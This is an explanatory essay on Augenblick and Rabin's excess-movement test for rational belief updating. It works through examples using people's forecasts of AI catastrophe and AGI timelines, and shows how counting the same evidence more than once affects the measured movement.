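# Testing one forecaster's updates for excess belief movement: AI risk, AI timelines and the repeated counting of evidence

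## What it means for a forecaster's updates to be rational

Researchers, writers and technology executives often state in public how likely they think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Others give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. These forecasts change. A person may say 10% one year, 30% the next, 15% after a reassuring conversation and 40% after the release of a new model. Nobody can yet check her forecasts against the outcome, and nobody else has read everything she read in between. The question is whether an outsider can tell from the sequence of numbers alone that she is updating badly.

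The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test for sequences of this kind in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), published in final form in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021. They open with an invented observer, Abigail, who gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next presidential election. She moves to 54% and then 78% after two startling revelations, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. One way to judge her is to ask experts how much each piece of news should have changed her estimate. Augenblick and Rabin showed that a judge can partly assess her rationality without evaluating the news, because a rational person's changes of mind must bring, on average, a matching gain in certainty.

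A forecaster's updates are rational, in the narrow sense used here, if she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the theorem that determines how much a new observation should change a belief. She can be rational in this sense and still be ignorant, unlucky or wrong.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and one update

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1:4, or one chance in favor to four against. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts the odds back to a probability, 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

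The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Bayes' rule then needs a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient in five is sick, so the odds that a patient is sick are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30 = 3. It raises the odds to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. A negative result occurs for 10% of the sick and 70% of the healthy, so its likelihood ratio is 1/7. It lowers the odds to 1:28, a probability of about 3%.

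How far evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under each. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this with a murder mystery. If one suspect would use a lead pipe 60% of the time and another 6% of the time, finding that the killer used one shifts the odds tenfold toward the first suspect. The shift would be the same if the chances were 10% and 1%. Likewise, an impressive new AI model is evidence for AGI by 2035 only to the extent that such a model was more probable if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. A forecaster who thought the model nearly certain in both cases should barely change her forecast when it is released, however much it impresses her.

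### The martingale property

Before the test, the same patient has a 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% chance of a positive result and a 58% chance of a negative one. So his doctor expects to move to 43% with probability 0.42 and to 3% with probability 0.58. Before rounding, the weighted average of those two figures is exactly 20%, the probability she started with.

This holds for any evidence whatever. Write H for the event and E for the evidence, and split H into the part that comes with E and the part that comes without it:

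P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by its chance of coming about. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule the name in his title, and LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site where he published it, lists two older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Economists and statisticians speak of the martingale property, a martingale being a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. For a belief stream, the dated series of probabilities that one person gives to one fixed event, it reads

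E[p(t+1) | everything she knows at t] = p(t).

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), written when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Her probability of catastrophe today must then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She has an 80% chance of rising 8 points and a 20% chance of falling 32, so her expected change is zero (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32).

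The martingale property requires a rational person's expected update to be zero, but she may still be able to predict its direction. In the GPT-6 example, she is 80% sure that her probability will rise. The direction is unpredictable only when a rise and a fall are equally likely.

This mistake leads people to accuse forecasters of irrationality. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that a better Bayesian watches others update slowly in directions she foresaw years earlier, while her own beliefs move at random. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replied that steady drift in one direction is common among good forecasts and usually not a sign of irrationality. Someone who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election should expect the next piece of news to favour him, and might go to 63% if it does and to 54% if it does not. The expected change is zero if good news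 is twice as likely as bad.

Forecasts on questions with a deadline drift even more plainly. Suppose an event has a constant 1% chance of happening each year for ten years. The probability that it happens by the deadline is 9.6%, and after one year without the event it is 8.6%. The forecaster is 99% sure in advance that she will make this cut, and there is a 1% chance that the event happens and she goes to 100% (own arithmetic).

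Worry can also rise predictably. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which a passenger on a riverboat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill him. A mile down, he will see a sign if there is no waterfall. His chance of dying is 8% now, and he is 80% sure that it will be 10% in a mile, although he also thinks he will survive. Someone who thinks AGI probable, and catastrophe improbable even with AGI, may likewise grow more worried each year that progress doesn't stall. Her earlier beliefs limit how far her worry should rise, though, just as a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% instead of 10% has not followed his own.

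Carlsmith notes that a rational person never has more than a one-in-x chance of seeing her probability multiply by x. If she is at 1%, her chance of ever reaching 10% is at most one in ten, because her current probability must equal the average of her possible future probabilities. If that chance were greater than one in ten, the futures in which she reaches 10% would contribute more than 1% to the average, and no other future can contribute less than zero, so the average would exceed 1%. Her chance of ever doubling to 2% is at most a half, so one doubling is no sign of bad updating.

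Carlsmith applied this reasoning to himself. He had published a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant once he encountered such systems, so he judged the 5% too low.

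Anyone who notices that a person's average future probability differs from her present one can also make money from her. In Carlsmith's example, she agrees to sell a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. She will sell it for $30, but only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, in which case she thinks the ticket will be worth $20. When GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, her probability of catastrophe is 50%, so she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

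The forecaster should also expect an average change of zero given anything she already knows, including whether her last change was up or down and whether her present probability is high or low. Outsiders can therefore test this property using her published probabilities, which are among the things she knew.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two pieces with ratios of 3 and 2 have a combined ratio of 6. "Independent" here means that, whether we suppose the event will happen or suppose it will not, the first piece doesn't change the probability of the second. Much of what a person reads about AI is not independent in this sense.

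Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model has passed a difficult test of research skill. A newspaper reports the result the next day, and a well-known expert comments on the story the day after. A forecaster who reads all three has only one piece of evidence. Repeated counting is the error of updating on reports as if they were independent when they rest wholly or partly on the same evidence.

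Suppose the result has a likelihood ratio of 3 for AGI by some fixed date, and the forecaster starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9. Applying the ratio once raises her odds to 3:9, or 25%. If she applies it again for the newspaper story, she reaches 9:9, or 50%, and applying it a third time for the expert's comment takes her to 27:9, or 75%. She has in effect used a ratio of 27 instead of 3, so her probability has risen by 65 percentage points when the evidence justified 15.

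A rational forecaster judges each report in light of the earlier ones. Once the laboratory has announced the result, the newspaper story should move the forecaster's odds only by the ratio of two probabilities, both of which take the announcement as given: the probability of the story if AGI is coming by that date, and its probability if AGI is not. If the newspaper would have run the story either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not move. The expert's comment would carry some information of its own if she had rerun the test herself, or if she would have known of any flaw and mentioned none. Its ratio might then be 1.2 or 1.5. Repeated counting is therefore a matter of degree, since a forecaster can be right to update on a report but update too far.

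Two sets of experiments suggest that the error is common. Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate an unknown number from computer signals of equal quality. One group saw four independent signals, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, whose average is 7.75. The other group saw the first signal, 12, and then three messages that each averaged the 12 with one of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. A participant who works out the original signals and averages them gets 7.75, while one who averages the four messages gets about 9.9, because the 12 is part of every message. The participants knew exactly how the messages were produced and had to pass control questions first, yet on average they treated the messages as partly independent.

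Most participants, though, were either close to fully correct or close to fully naive, a split the average doesn't show. The error almost disappeared when there were only two messages to combine, and most people answered correctly once they had seen both versions side by side. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that people can do the arithmetic but often fail to notice the problem.

The experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) are closer to the news story. In them, 240 people read invented articles about the Japanese economy. Some read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, some read four that all cited the same expert, and some read only one. Everyone also read one pessimistic article. Compared with people who read one optimistic article, confidence that the economy would improve was 15 points higher (out of 100) among those who read four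 experts and 13 points higher among those who read one expert cited four times. The 2-point gap was not statistically significant, and participants could mostly identify which sources they had seen.

Yousif and colleagues noted that the first result might not reflect an error, since four journalists who each choose to rely on one expert may have vetted him. They therefore repeated the study with essays by students, who could not have checked anything, and the gap was 1 point. The participants were online volunteers with no stake in a subject that was new to them. Neither study tested whether, or how often, people who think about AI for a living make the same error.

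### Questions that resolve and questions that may not

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and the probability goes to 0 or 1. Abigail's question resolves on election night. Once a forecaster has answered hundreds of such questions, anyone can check whether the events she called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. Lewis notes that detecting sluggish or underconfident updating this way takes a substantial record across many questions.

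Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked against a record of many outcomes. The catastrophe is one event, it may not resolve for decades, and in the worst case nobody would be left to score the forecast. A forecast of AGI by a stated year will resolve by the end of that year, if people can agree on what counts as AGI, but it also yields only one outcome. If a forecaster said 20% and the event did not happen, that outcome does not clearly show whether her forecast was right.

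Augenblick and Rabin's test avoids this difficulty because it uses only the stated probabilities for one fixed event, so the tester doesn't need to know the outcome or the evidence. It compares the sum of the squared changes in those probabilities with the fall in uncertainty. If the updates are rational, the two should be equal on average between any two dates, so the test can be applied to a question that is still open.

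A forecaster can update often and still be rational. The LessWrong post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that, under reasonable assumptions, a rational person could change their estimate by one percentage point in most weeks, although it advises against aiming to do so.

Because the test uses so little information, it fails to detect many problems. A person passes if her numbers would be rational for someone watching a quite different stream of evidence, however badly she misread the real one. A person who never saw an important result also passes, which Augenblick and Rabin regard as partly an advantage, since missing news is not the same as mishandling it. The same reasoning applies to gaps in the record. If a rational forecaster changes her mind every week but publishes a number only twice a year, the published numbers still have the martingale property,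 as though six months of news had reached her in one day.

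## How the test compares movement with uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin compute two numbers from a belief stream: how much the forecaster changed her mind, and how much surer she became.

Movement measures how much a forecaster changed her mind, and is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Abigail, an invented election watcher, went from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then to 44%. Her changes were 0.19, 0.24 and −0.34, whose squares are 0.0361, 0.0576 and 0.1156, so her movement is about 0.209. Squaring makes a fall count the same as a rise of equal size, and one change of 20 points count as much as four changes of 10.

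Uncertainty measures how unsure the forecaster is at a given moment and equals p(1 − p), where p is her probability that the event will happen. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, falls to 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and is zero at 0% and 100%. This is the variance of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes a fall in uncertainty as a drop in the perceived variance of the outcome.

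Uncertainty reduction is uncertainty at the start of a period minus uncertainty at its end. Abigail's uncertainty was 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 when she began and 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464 after her third revision. Her uncertainty reduction is therefore −0.019, which means she ended slightly less sure than she started, although she had changed her mind a great deal.

Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction, which for Abigail is 0.209 − (−0.019) = 0.228 (own arithmetic). Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecaster's excess movement has an expected value of zero between any two dates, whatever kind of news reaches her in between. A single stream of forecasts can still have a large positive or negative excess by chance.

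### The one-step formula

The proof needs only school algebra. Suppose a forecaster's probability is p today and q at her next revision. Then

movement = (q − p)² = q² − 2pq + p²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = p − p² − q + q²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

excess movement = 2p² − 2pq − p + q = (1 − 2p) × (q − p).

The q² terms cancel, leaving an excess of (1 − 2p)(q − p). Because p is already known, the expected excess is (1 − 2p) times the expected change, which is zero for a rational forecaster by the martingale property. The test therefore doesn't require knowing what news the forecaster expected. Of two forecasters at 20%, one might be waiting for a decisive result and the other for a series of weak hints, but if both are rational, each one's expected next probability is 20%.

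In the earlier example, the test moves the doctor's probability from 20% to about 43% or about 3%. The squared change averages 0.038 over the two results. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.16 before the test to 0.122 after it (own arithmetic), although a positive result leaves the doctor less certain than before.

In a longer stream, the uncertainty at the end of each step is also the uncertainty at the start of the next, so the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain. The excess movement of the whole stream is the sum of (1 − 2p) × (q − p) over its steps. Each term has expectation zero, given everything the forecaster knew when the step began, so the sum does too. This argument requires only the martingale property. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, point out that this is a weaker condition than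 having correct beliefs, which would also require the right starting probability and full use of the evidence.

### What the formula detects

The factor 1 − 2p is negative above 50% and positive below it, so excess movement is positive when the forecaster moves toward 50% and negative when she moves away from it. A step of a given size has a larger effect the farther from 50% it starts. For example, a drop of five points adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 if it starts at 90%, but only 0.01 if it starts at 60%.

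So the test measures a tendency to drift back toward one half, the point of greatest uncertainty. Suppose that whenever a forecaster is at 75%, her next probability averages 70%. Whether she is too confident, forgets some of what she knew, or reacts too strongly to news against her view, her expected excess is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 each time. If her next probability averaged 80% instead, she would be failing to use evidence she already had, and her expected excess would be −0.025.

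A step that begins at exactly 50% adds nothing to excess movement, wherever it ends, because its movement equals its reduction in uncertainty. Going from 50% to 75%, for example, produces movement of 0.0625 and cuts uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.1875, also by 0.0625. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that the test therefore cannot detect the error of a person who starts a hundred questions at 50% and moves to 75% on every one, although she plainly violates the martingale property, since she should have started higher.

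The test is nearly as bad at detecting a steady drift that passes through 50%. A forecaster who moves steadily from 20% to 80% in one-point steps has movement of 60 × 0.0001 = 0.006 and no uncertainty reduction, because 20% and 80% are equally uncertain. Her positive excess before 50% nearly cancels her negative excess after it (own arithmetic).

Other tests of the martingale property also multiply the forecaster's next change in belief by a quantity she already knows. If she is rational, the product has an expected value of zero, whichever quantity the tester chooses. Multiplying by 1 tests for drift in one direction. Multiplying by her previous change tests whether her revisions tend to reverse or to continue. Augenblick and Rabin chose 1 − 2p partly because it compares her current probability with a fixed point, one half, so the tester doesn't have to decide how long a reversal should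 take. This is especially useful when a forecaster publishes a probability three times in one month and then not for a year.

### Two coins, and questions that resolve

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone who watches two fair coins land one after the other and tracks the probability that both are heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, her estimate rises to 50%. If it lands tails, her estimate falls to zero and stays there. Each of the four possible outcomes has a probability of 25%.

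| Coins | Belief stream | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 | 3/16 | +1/8 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 | 3/16 | +1/8 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 | 3/16 | −1/8 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 | 3/16 | −1/8 |

The average movement is (5/16 + 5/16 + 1/16 + 1/16)/4 = 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and falls to zero in every case, so average movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. No single outcome has movement of 3/16, so a tester who saw only the first row would find too much movement, and one who saw only the last row would find too little. The watcher made no mistake in either case.

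The equality also holds after one coin flip. Movement is 1/16 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Uncertainty rises from 3/16 to 4/16 on heads and falls to zero on tails, an average fall of 1/16.

Suppose that someone tosses both coins behind a screen and announces only whether both were heads. The watcher's probability rises from 25% to 100% a quarter of the time, a movement of 9/16, and otherwise falls to zero, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is again 3/16 (own arithmetic). Revealing the result in stages changes the spread of possible movements but not their average.

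For any question that resolves, a forecaster who starts at p has an expected total movement of p(1 − p), including the last jump to 0 or 1. That is 0.25 for a starting forecast of 50%, 0.16 for 20%, 0.09 for 10% and 0.0475 for 5%. Augenblick and Lazarus restate this rule from Augenblick and Rabin's 2021 article in the same form.

Total movement can vary widely from one case to another. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Suppose the campaign is long and he has a 50% chance of avoiding one. If he does, the observer's probability that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and total movement is close to zero. If he makes a gaffe, her probability drops to zero, and total movement ranges from 0.25 for a gaffe on the first day to nearly 1 for one on the last. Movement averages 0.5 in the losing campaigns,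 which are half of all campaigns, so the overall average is 0.25 (own arithmetic).

At any date, a rational forecaster's expected movement from then until resolution equals her uncertainty at that date, whatever has happened before. Abigail's expected total movement was 0.2275 at the start. She has already moved 0.209 and, at 44%, should expect to move another 0.2464. Her expected total is now about 0.456, twice the original figure (own arithmetic).

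For questions that are still open, as most questions about AI are, the test compares movement with the reduction in uncertainty so far. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives two independent signals, each correct three times in four. Five-eighths of the time the signals agree, and she moves to 75% and then 90%, or to 25% and then 10%. Her movement is then 0.085 and her uncertainty reduction is 0.16. The other three-eighths of the time the signals conflict, and she moves to 75% or 25% and then back to 50%, with movement of 0.125 and no uncertainty reduction. Movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.1, although she never learns the answer.

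### Short streams worked by hand

The table below applies the definitions to streams a forecaster might publish (own calculations). The second and third rows extend the first to the moment when the outcome becomes known.

| Belief stream | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90%, then the event happens | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
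| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90%, then it does not | 0.85 | 0.25 | +0.60 |
| 5, 10, 20, 40% | 0.0525 | −0.1925 | +0.245 |

The forecaster who goes from 50% to 90% in four ten-point steps has become much surer with very little movement. If she is rational and always moves by ten points, each step is equally likely to be a rise or a fall, so the probability of four rises in a row is 1/16. Four rises are therefore mild evidence that she updates too slowly and could have gone most of the way to 90% when the first news arrived.

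Adding up the formula's value for each step gives the same answer. The step from 50% contributes 0, and the steps from 60%, 70% and 80% contribute −0.02, −0.04 and −0.06.

If the event then happens, a last step of ten points takes her to 100% and her excess falls to −0.20. If it does not, she drops 90 points at once, which adds 0.81 to her movement and raises her excess to +0.60. The outcome of a single question can therefore turn a record with far too little movement into one with far too much. But weighting the two outcomes by her own 90% forecast gives 0.9 × (−0.20) + 0.1 × 0.60 = −0.12, which was her excess before the question resolved, so adding a resolution doesn't change the expected excess.

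The test finds a large positive excess for the forecaster who goes from 5% to 40% without reversing, whereas it found sluggish updating on the way from 50% to 90%. Her steps contribute 0.045, 0.08 and 0.12, all positive because each moves her forecast toward 50%. Her movement is small, and almost four-fifths of the excess comes from the rise in her uncertainty from 0.0475 to 0.24.

A rational forecaster can also produce this stream. Suppose her probability starts at 5% and, at each of up to three revisions, is equally likely to double or drop to zero. She has a 1/2 chance of going straight to zero, with an excess of −0.045; a 1/4 chance of reaching 10% before dropping to zero, with an excess of −0.035; a 1/8 chance of reaching 20% before dropping to zero, with an excess of +0.005; and a 1/8 chance of reaching 40%, with an excess of +0.245. The weighted average excess is exactly zero (own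 arithmetic).

If a forecaster starts with a low probability of catastrophe and grows more alarmed, her record shows positive excess movement even if she never reverses direction. We would need many such forecasters, or many such questions, to tell whether enough probabilities fell to balance those that rose. How large an excess a single record must show before it counts against the forecaster depends on how much rational forecasters' records vary.

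Averages over many records are easier to read as a ratio. Augenblick and Rabin divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction and call the result normalised excess movement. The rational benchmark is 1, and a value of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the benchmark. The ratio is of little use for a single open question. For the stream from 5% to 40%, it would be 0.0525/(−0.1925), or about −0.27, which has no sensible interpretation.

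### Why the changes have to be squared

The problem with adding up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs, is that a rational forecaster's expected total then depends on how finely the news is divided. Abigail's total would be 19 + 24 + 34 = 77 percentage points.

A forecaster who starts at 50% moves 50 points if the answer arrives all at once. If a signal first takes her to 25% or 75%, she moves 25 points, then an average of 37.5 more when the answer arrives, for a total of 62.5. If she instead moves up or down one point at a time, with equal chances, until she reaches 0% or 100%, she takes 2,500 steps on average and so travels 2,500 points, fifty times as far as in the first case. In all three cases, her squared changes add up to 0.25 on average, with probabilities on a 0-to-1 scale (own arithmetic).

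Squares behave this way because of what happens when one change follows another. If the forecaster moves by a and then by b, the square of her overall change is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

If a forecast changes by a and then by b, the square of the overall change is a² + b² + 2ab. Whatever a was, b has an expected value of zero, so the 2ab term averages out to zero. The expected square of the overall change therefore equals the expected sum of the squares of its parts, however many parts there are. This means that gaps in a published record don't change the benchmark. Absolute changes don't have this property, because a rise followed by an equal fall cancels out in the overall change but counts twice in the sum.

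The expected sum of absolute changes has a ceiling that grows with the number of revisions. Mertens and Zamir (1977), in *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale*, showed that for a large number of revisions n, the highest expected total for any martingale between 0 and 1 is about √n times a constant that depends on the starting probability p. De Meyer (1996), in *The Maximal Variation of a Bounded Martingale and the Central Limit Theorem*, describes the constant as the height of the normal, or bell-shaped, curve at the point with a share p of the area to its left. From 50% the constant is about 0.4, so the highest expected total is around 4, or 400 percentage points, for a hundred revisions and around 8 for four hundred (own arithmetic). Augenblick and Rabin note that with small enough steps, the total can exceed any chosen limit almost every time.

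### The version with logarithms

Squares are not the only choice. Augenblick and Rabin describe a whole family of paired measures for which expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. The best-known alternative uses the measures of information theory. Uncertainty becomes Shannon entropy,

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and the movement from p to q becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability distribution lies from an old one,

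q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The difference between movement and uncertainty reduction for one step then simplifies to

ln((1 − p)/p) × (q − p).

The logarithmic version uses the same change in probability with a different weight. This weight is also zero at one half, positive below it and negative above it, so the test still detects drift toward the middle. But the weight's size has no upper limit. At 90%, the sizes are 0.8 with squares and 2.2 with logarithms, and at 99.9% they are 0.998 and 6.9.

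The choice of measure matters for people who give small probabilities to a catastrophe. Squared movement is 0.0001 for both a change from 1% to 2% and a change from 50% to 51%. Kullback–Leibler movement is about 0.0039 for the first and 0.0002 for the second, some twenty times less (own arithmetic). There is a good case for the Kullback–Leibler measure, since moving from 1% to 2% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, while moving from 50% to 51% takes only 1.04. However, it gives infinite movement to anyone who rounds a tiny risk down to 0% and later publishes 1%. Augenblick and Rabin chose squares mainly because the formulas are transparent and familiar to economists, and they do not claim that squares detect errors best.

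*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) explains when a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty match. It defines the uncertainty in a belief as the loss a person expects from making some decision without knowing the truth, and the information in a piece of news as its value for that decision. If both measures come from the same decision, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected information.

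The squared measure of movement corresponds to a decision problem in which a forecaster states a probability and is penalized by her squared error. If she believes p, her best answer is p, and her expected penalty is p(1 − p). If news moves her belief to q but she leaves her answer at p, her expected penalty is (q − p)² higher than if she had updated it. Movement is therefore the reduction in penalty she expects from updating her answer, given her new belief. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one gives entropy as the measure of uncertainty and Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of movement. According to Augenblick and Rabin, Frankel and Kamenica also found that some measures in the wider family allow negative movement, and narrowed the family to exclude them.

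### Where the idea came from

Augenblick and Rabin call their result simple and not difficult to prove, and they credit others who had it first. Mertens and Zamir used a footnote to state the rule for questions that resolve, on the way to their theorem about absolute changes. A few years earlier, Dubins (1972), in *Sharp Bounds for the Total Variance of Uniformly Bounded Semimartingales*, had studied sequences between 0 and 1 that tend to fall. If such a sequence starts at p, the variances of its steps can add up to almost p(2 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, the total can approach 0.75, three times the rational total, so a forecaster whose probabilities tend to decline can move far more than a rational one.

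The identity has also appeared in the economics of entertainment. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models an audience that enjoys learning how something ends. A moment has more suspense when the audience's next belief has greater variance, and more surprise when its belief has just moved farther. If the audience is rational and will learn the ending, its starting belief fixes the expected sum of squared changes in its belief, so a novelist or game show designer can choose only how to spread that sum over time. Researchers who estimate the volatility of financial prices from rapid trading data also use a continuous-time version of the identity. To Augenblick and Rabin's knowledge, nobody had used it to test whether a person's updating is rational.

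The idea of testing for too much movement is older and comes from finance. If a share price is a rational forecast of the share's future dividends, the price should not swing more than those dividends warrant. Robert Shiller reported in 1981 that stock prices vary too much for changes in dividends to explain, and Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter published a related test the same year. Jeremy Stein later looked for overreaction in the options market. Augenblick and Lazarus explain that Shiller had to assume that investors always discount future money at the same rate. But the rate appears to vary a good deal, and economists still dispute what his result means.

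Augenblick and Rabin's test needs no model of a market because it compares a person's beliefs with one another. This works only because a probability has a fixed scale. A price that bounces between $0.01 and $0.99 a hundred times may be unremarkable if the asset could turn out to be worth $1,000 or leave its owner $1,000 in debt, since the bounces are tiny compared with the possible gains and losses. That explanation doesn't work for a probability that bounces between 1% and 99%, because the event either happens or doesn't, so the probability alone determines the variance. If a forecaster publishes an expected year for AGI without saying how widely her guesses spread around it, an outsider can't tell whether her estimate moves too much, just as someone who sees only the price can't tell whether the price does.

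## What repeated counting does to measured movement

A forecaster who counts one report three times ends up more confident than the evidence justifies. Whether the test finds too much movement in her record depends on when she counts the report again, what probability she started from, and whether she discovers the mistake. To work this out, we need a general description of biased updating.

### A model with two exponents

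Augenblick and Rabin use a model that goes back to the economist David Grether. It is Bayes' rule in odds, with two exponents added:

odds after the evidence = (odds before the evidence)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. If β is above 1, the forecaster overreacts, treating evidence as stronger than it is. With β = 2, she treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as 9. If β is below 1, she underreacts. The exponent α acts the same way on her earlier odds. An α below 1 pulls them toward 1:1, as if she had forgotten part of what she knew. This is base-rate neglect. An α above 1 exaggerates them, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of confirmation bias.

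Their example is a person who gives an event a 20% chance and then receives a signal that is right four times in five, so its likelihood ratio is 4 if it favors the event and 1/4 if it doesn't. The favorable signal comes 32% of the time. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation, which applies the one-step formula to their figures.

| Updating | α | β | After a favorable signal | After an unfavorable signal | Expected excess movement |
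|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1 | 50% | 5.9% | 0 |
| Overreaction | 1 | 2 | 80% | 1.5% | +0.040 |
| Underreaction | 1 | 1/2 | 33.3% | 11.1% | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect | 1/2 | 1 | 66.7% | 11.1% | +0.053 |
| Confirmation bias | 2 | 1 | 20% | 1.5% | −0.075 |

Augenblick and Rabin proved that these signs hold for a single signal of any strength, from any correct starting probability except 50%. With base-rate neglect, someone forgets part of her reasons for being at 20%, so she drifts back toward 50% whatever the signal. Someone who overreacts moves too far in both directions, but an unfavorable signal takes her only four points too low, since she has little room to fall, while a favorable one takes her 30 points too high. On average she ends up nearer to 50% than she began.

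The excess movement statistic doesn't always increase with bias. A person who underreacts so much that she ignores the signal never changes her belief, and her excess movement is zero.

To see how large the effects might be, Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who start at 50%, receive 20 signals that are each right 75% of the time, and then learn the truth. In the 2019 version of their paper, normalised excess movement came out as follows:

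| Value of the exponent | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β varies, α = 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| α varies, β = 1 | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

An overreactor with β = 1.25 moves 27% too much. The statistic happens to be close to β in this set-up. Base-rate neglect has a far larger effect because it compounds. With α = 0.75, a piece of evidence keeps only about 24% of its weight after five more updates (own arithmetic), so the forecaster never settles, and the figure would keep rising past 2.44, without limit, in a longer simulation.

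In the extreme case, α = 0, she remembers only the latest signal and goes back and forth between 75% and 25%. Augenblick and Rabin point out that she would still pass a calibration check, since the events she calls 75% likely happen 75% of the time.

The exponents can vary with sample size and the strength of the evidence, so they are not treated as fixed traits of a person. People tend to infer too much from small samples, which gives a β above 1, and too little from large ones. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people signals of sixteen different strengths. Participants overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and the switch came at signals that are right about 64% of the time. They treated very weak signals as roughly twice as strong as they were. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated updating errors person by person and found that overreaction was the most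 common pattern, followed by base-rate neglect. Only a few participants underreacted or gave their earlier probability too much weight.

### Counting a report again at once

Suppose a forecaster reads a laboratory's announcement and a newspaper story about it on the same afternoon, and treats them as independent evidence. If the result has a likelihood ratio of 3, she multiplies her odds by 3 × 3 = 3², which is overreaction with β = 2. Three reports of the same result, read together and treated this way, give β = 3.

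If the second report carries a little new information, β is lower. Suppose its likelihood ratio should be 1.2 given the announcement, but she uses 3. She then multiplies her odds by 9 instead of 3.6, which corresponds to a β of about 1.7 (own arithmetic).

Economists call this error correlation neglect, and *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) evaluates it among other models of belief updating. A person who makes this error need not overreact in general. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that someone with correlation neglect is an ordinary Bayesian when she receives only one signal. Her β is 1 for a result she reads about once and 2 for a result she reads about twice, so no single β describes her.

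If the forecaster starts at 50% and the signal is right 75% of the time, counting it twice takes her to 90% or 10% instead of 75% or 25%. Her movement is 0.4² = 0.16, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. The excess is zero, as it is for any step that begins at 50%, so the test does not detect the double counting before the question resolves.

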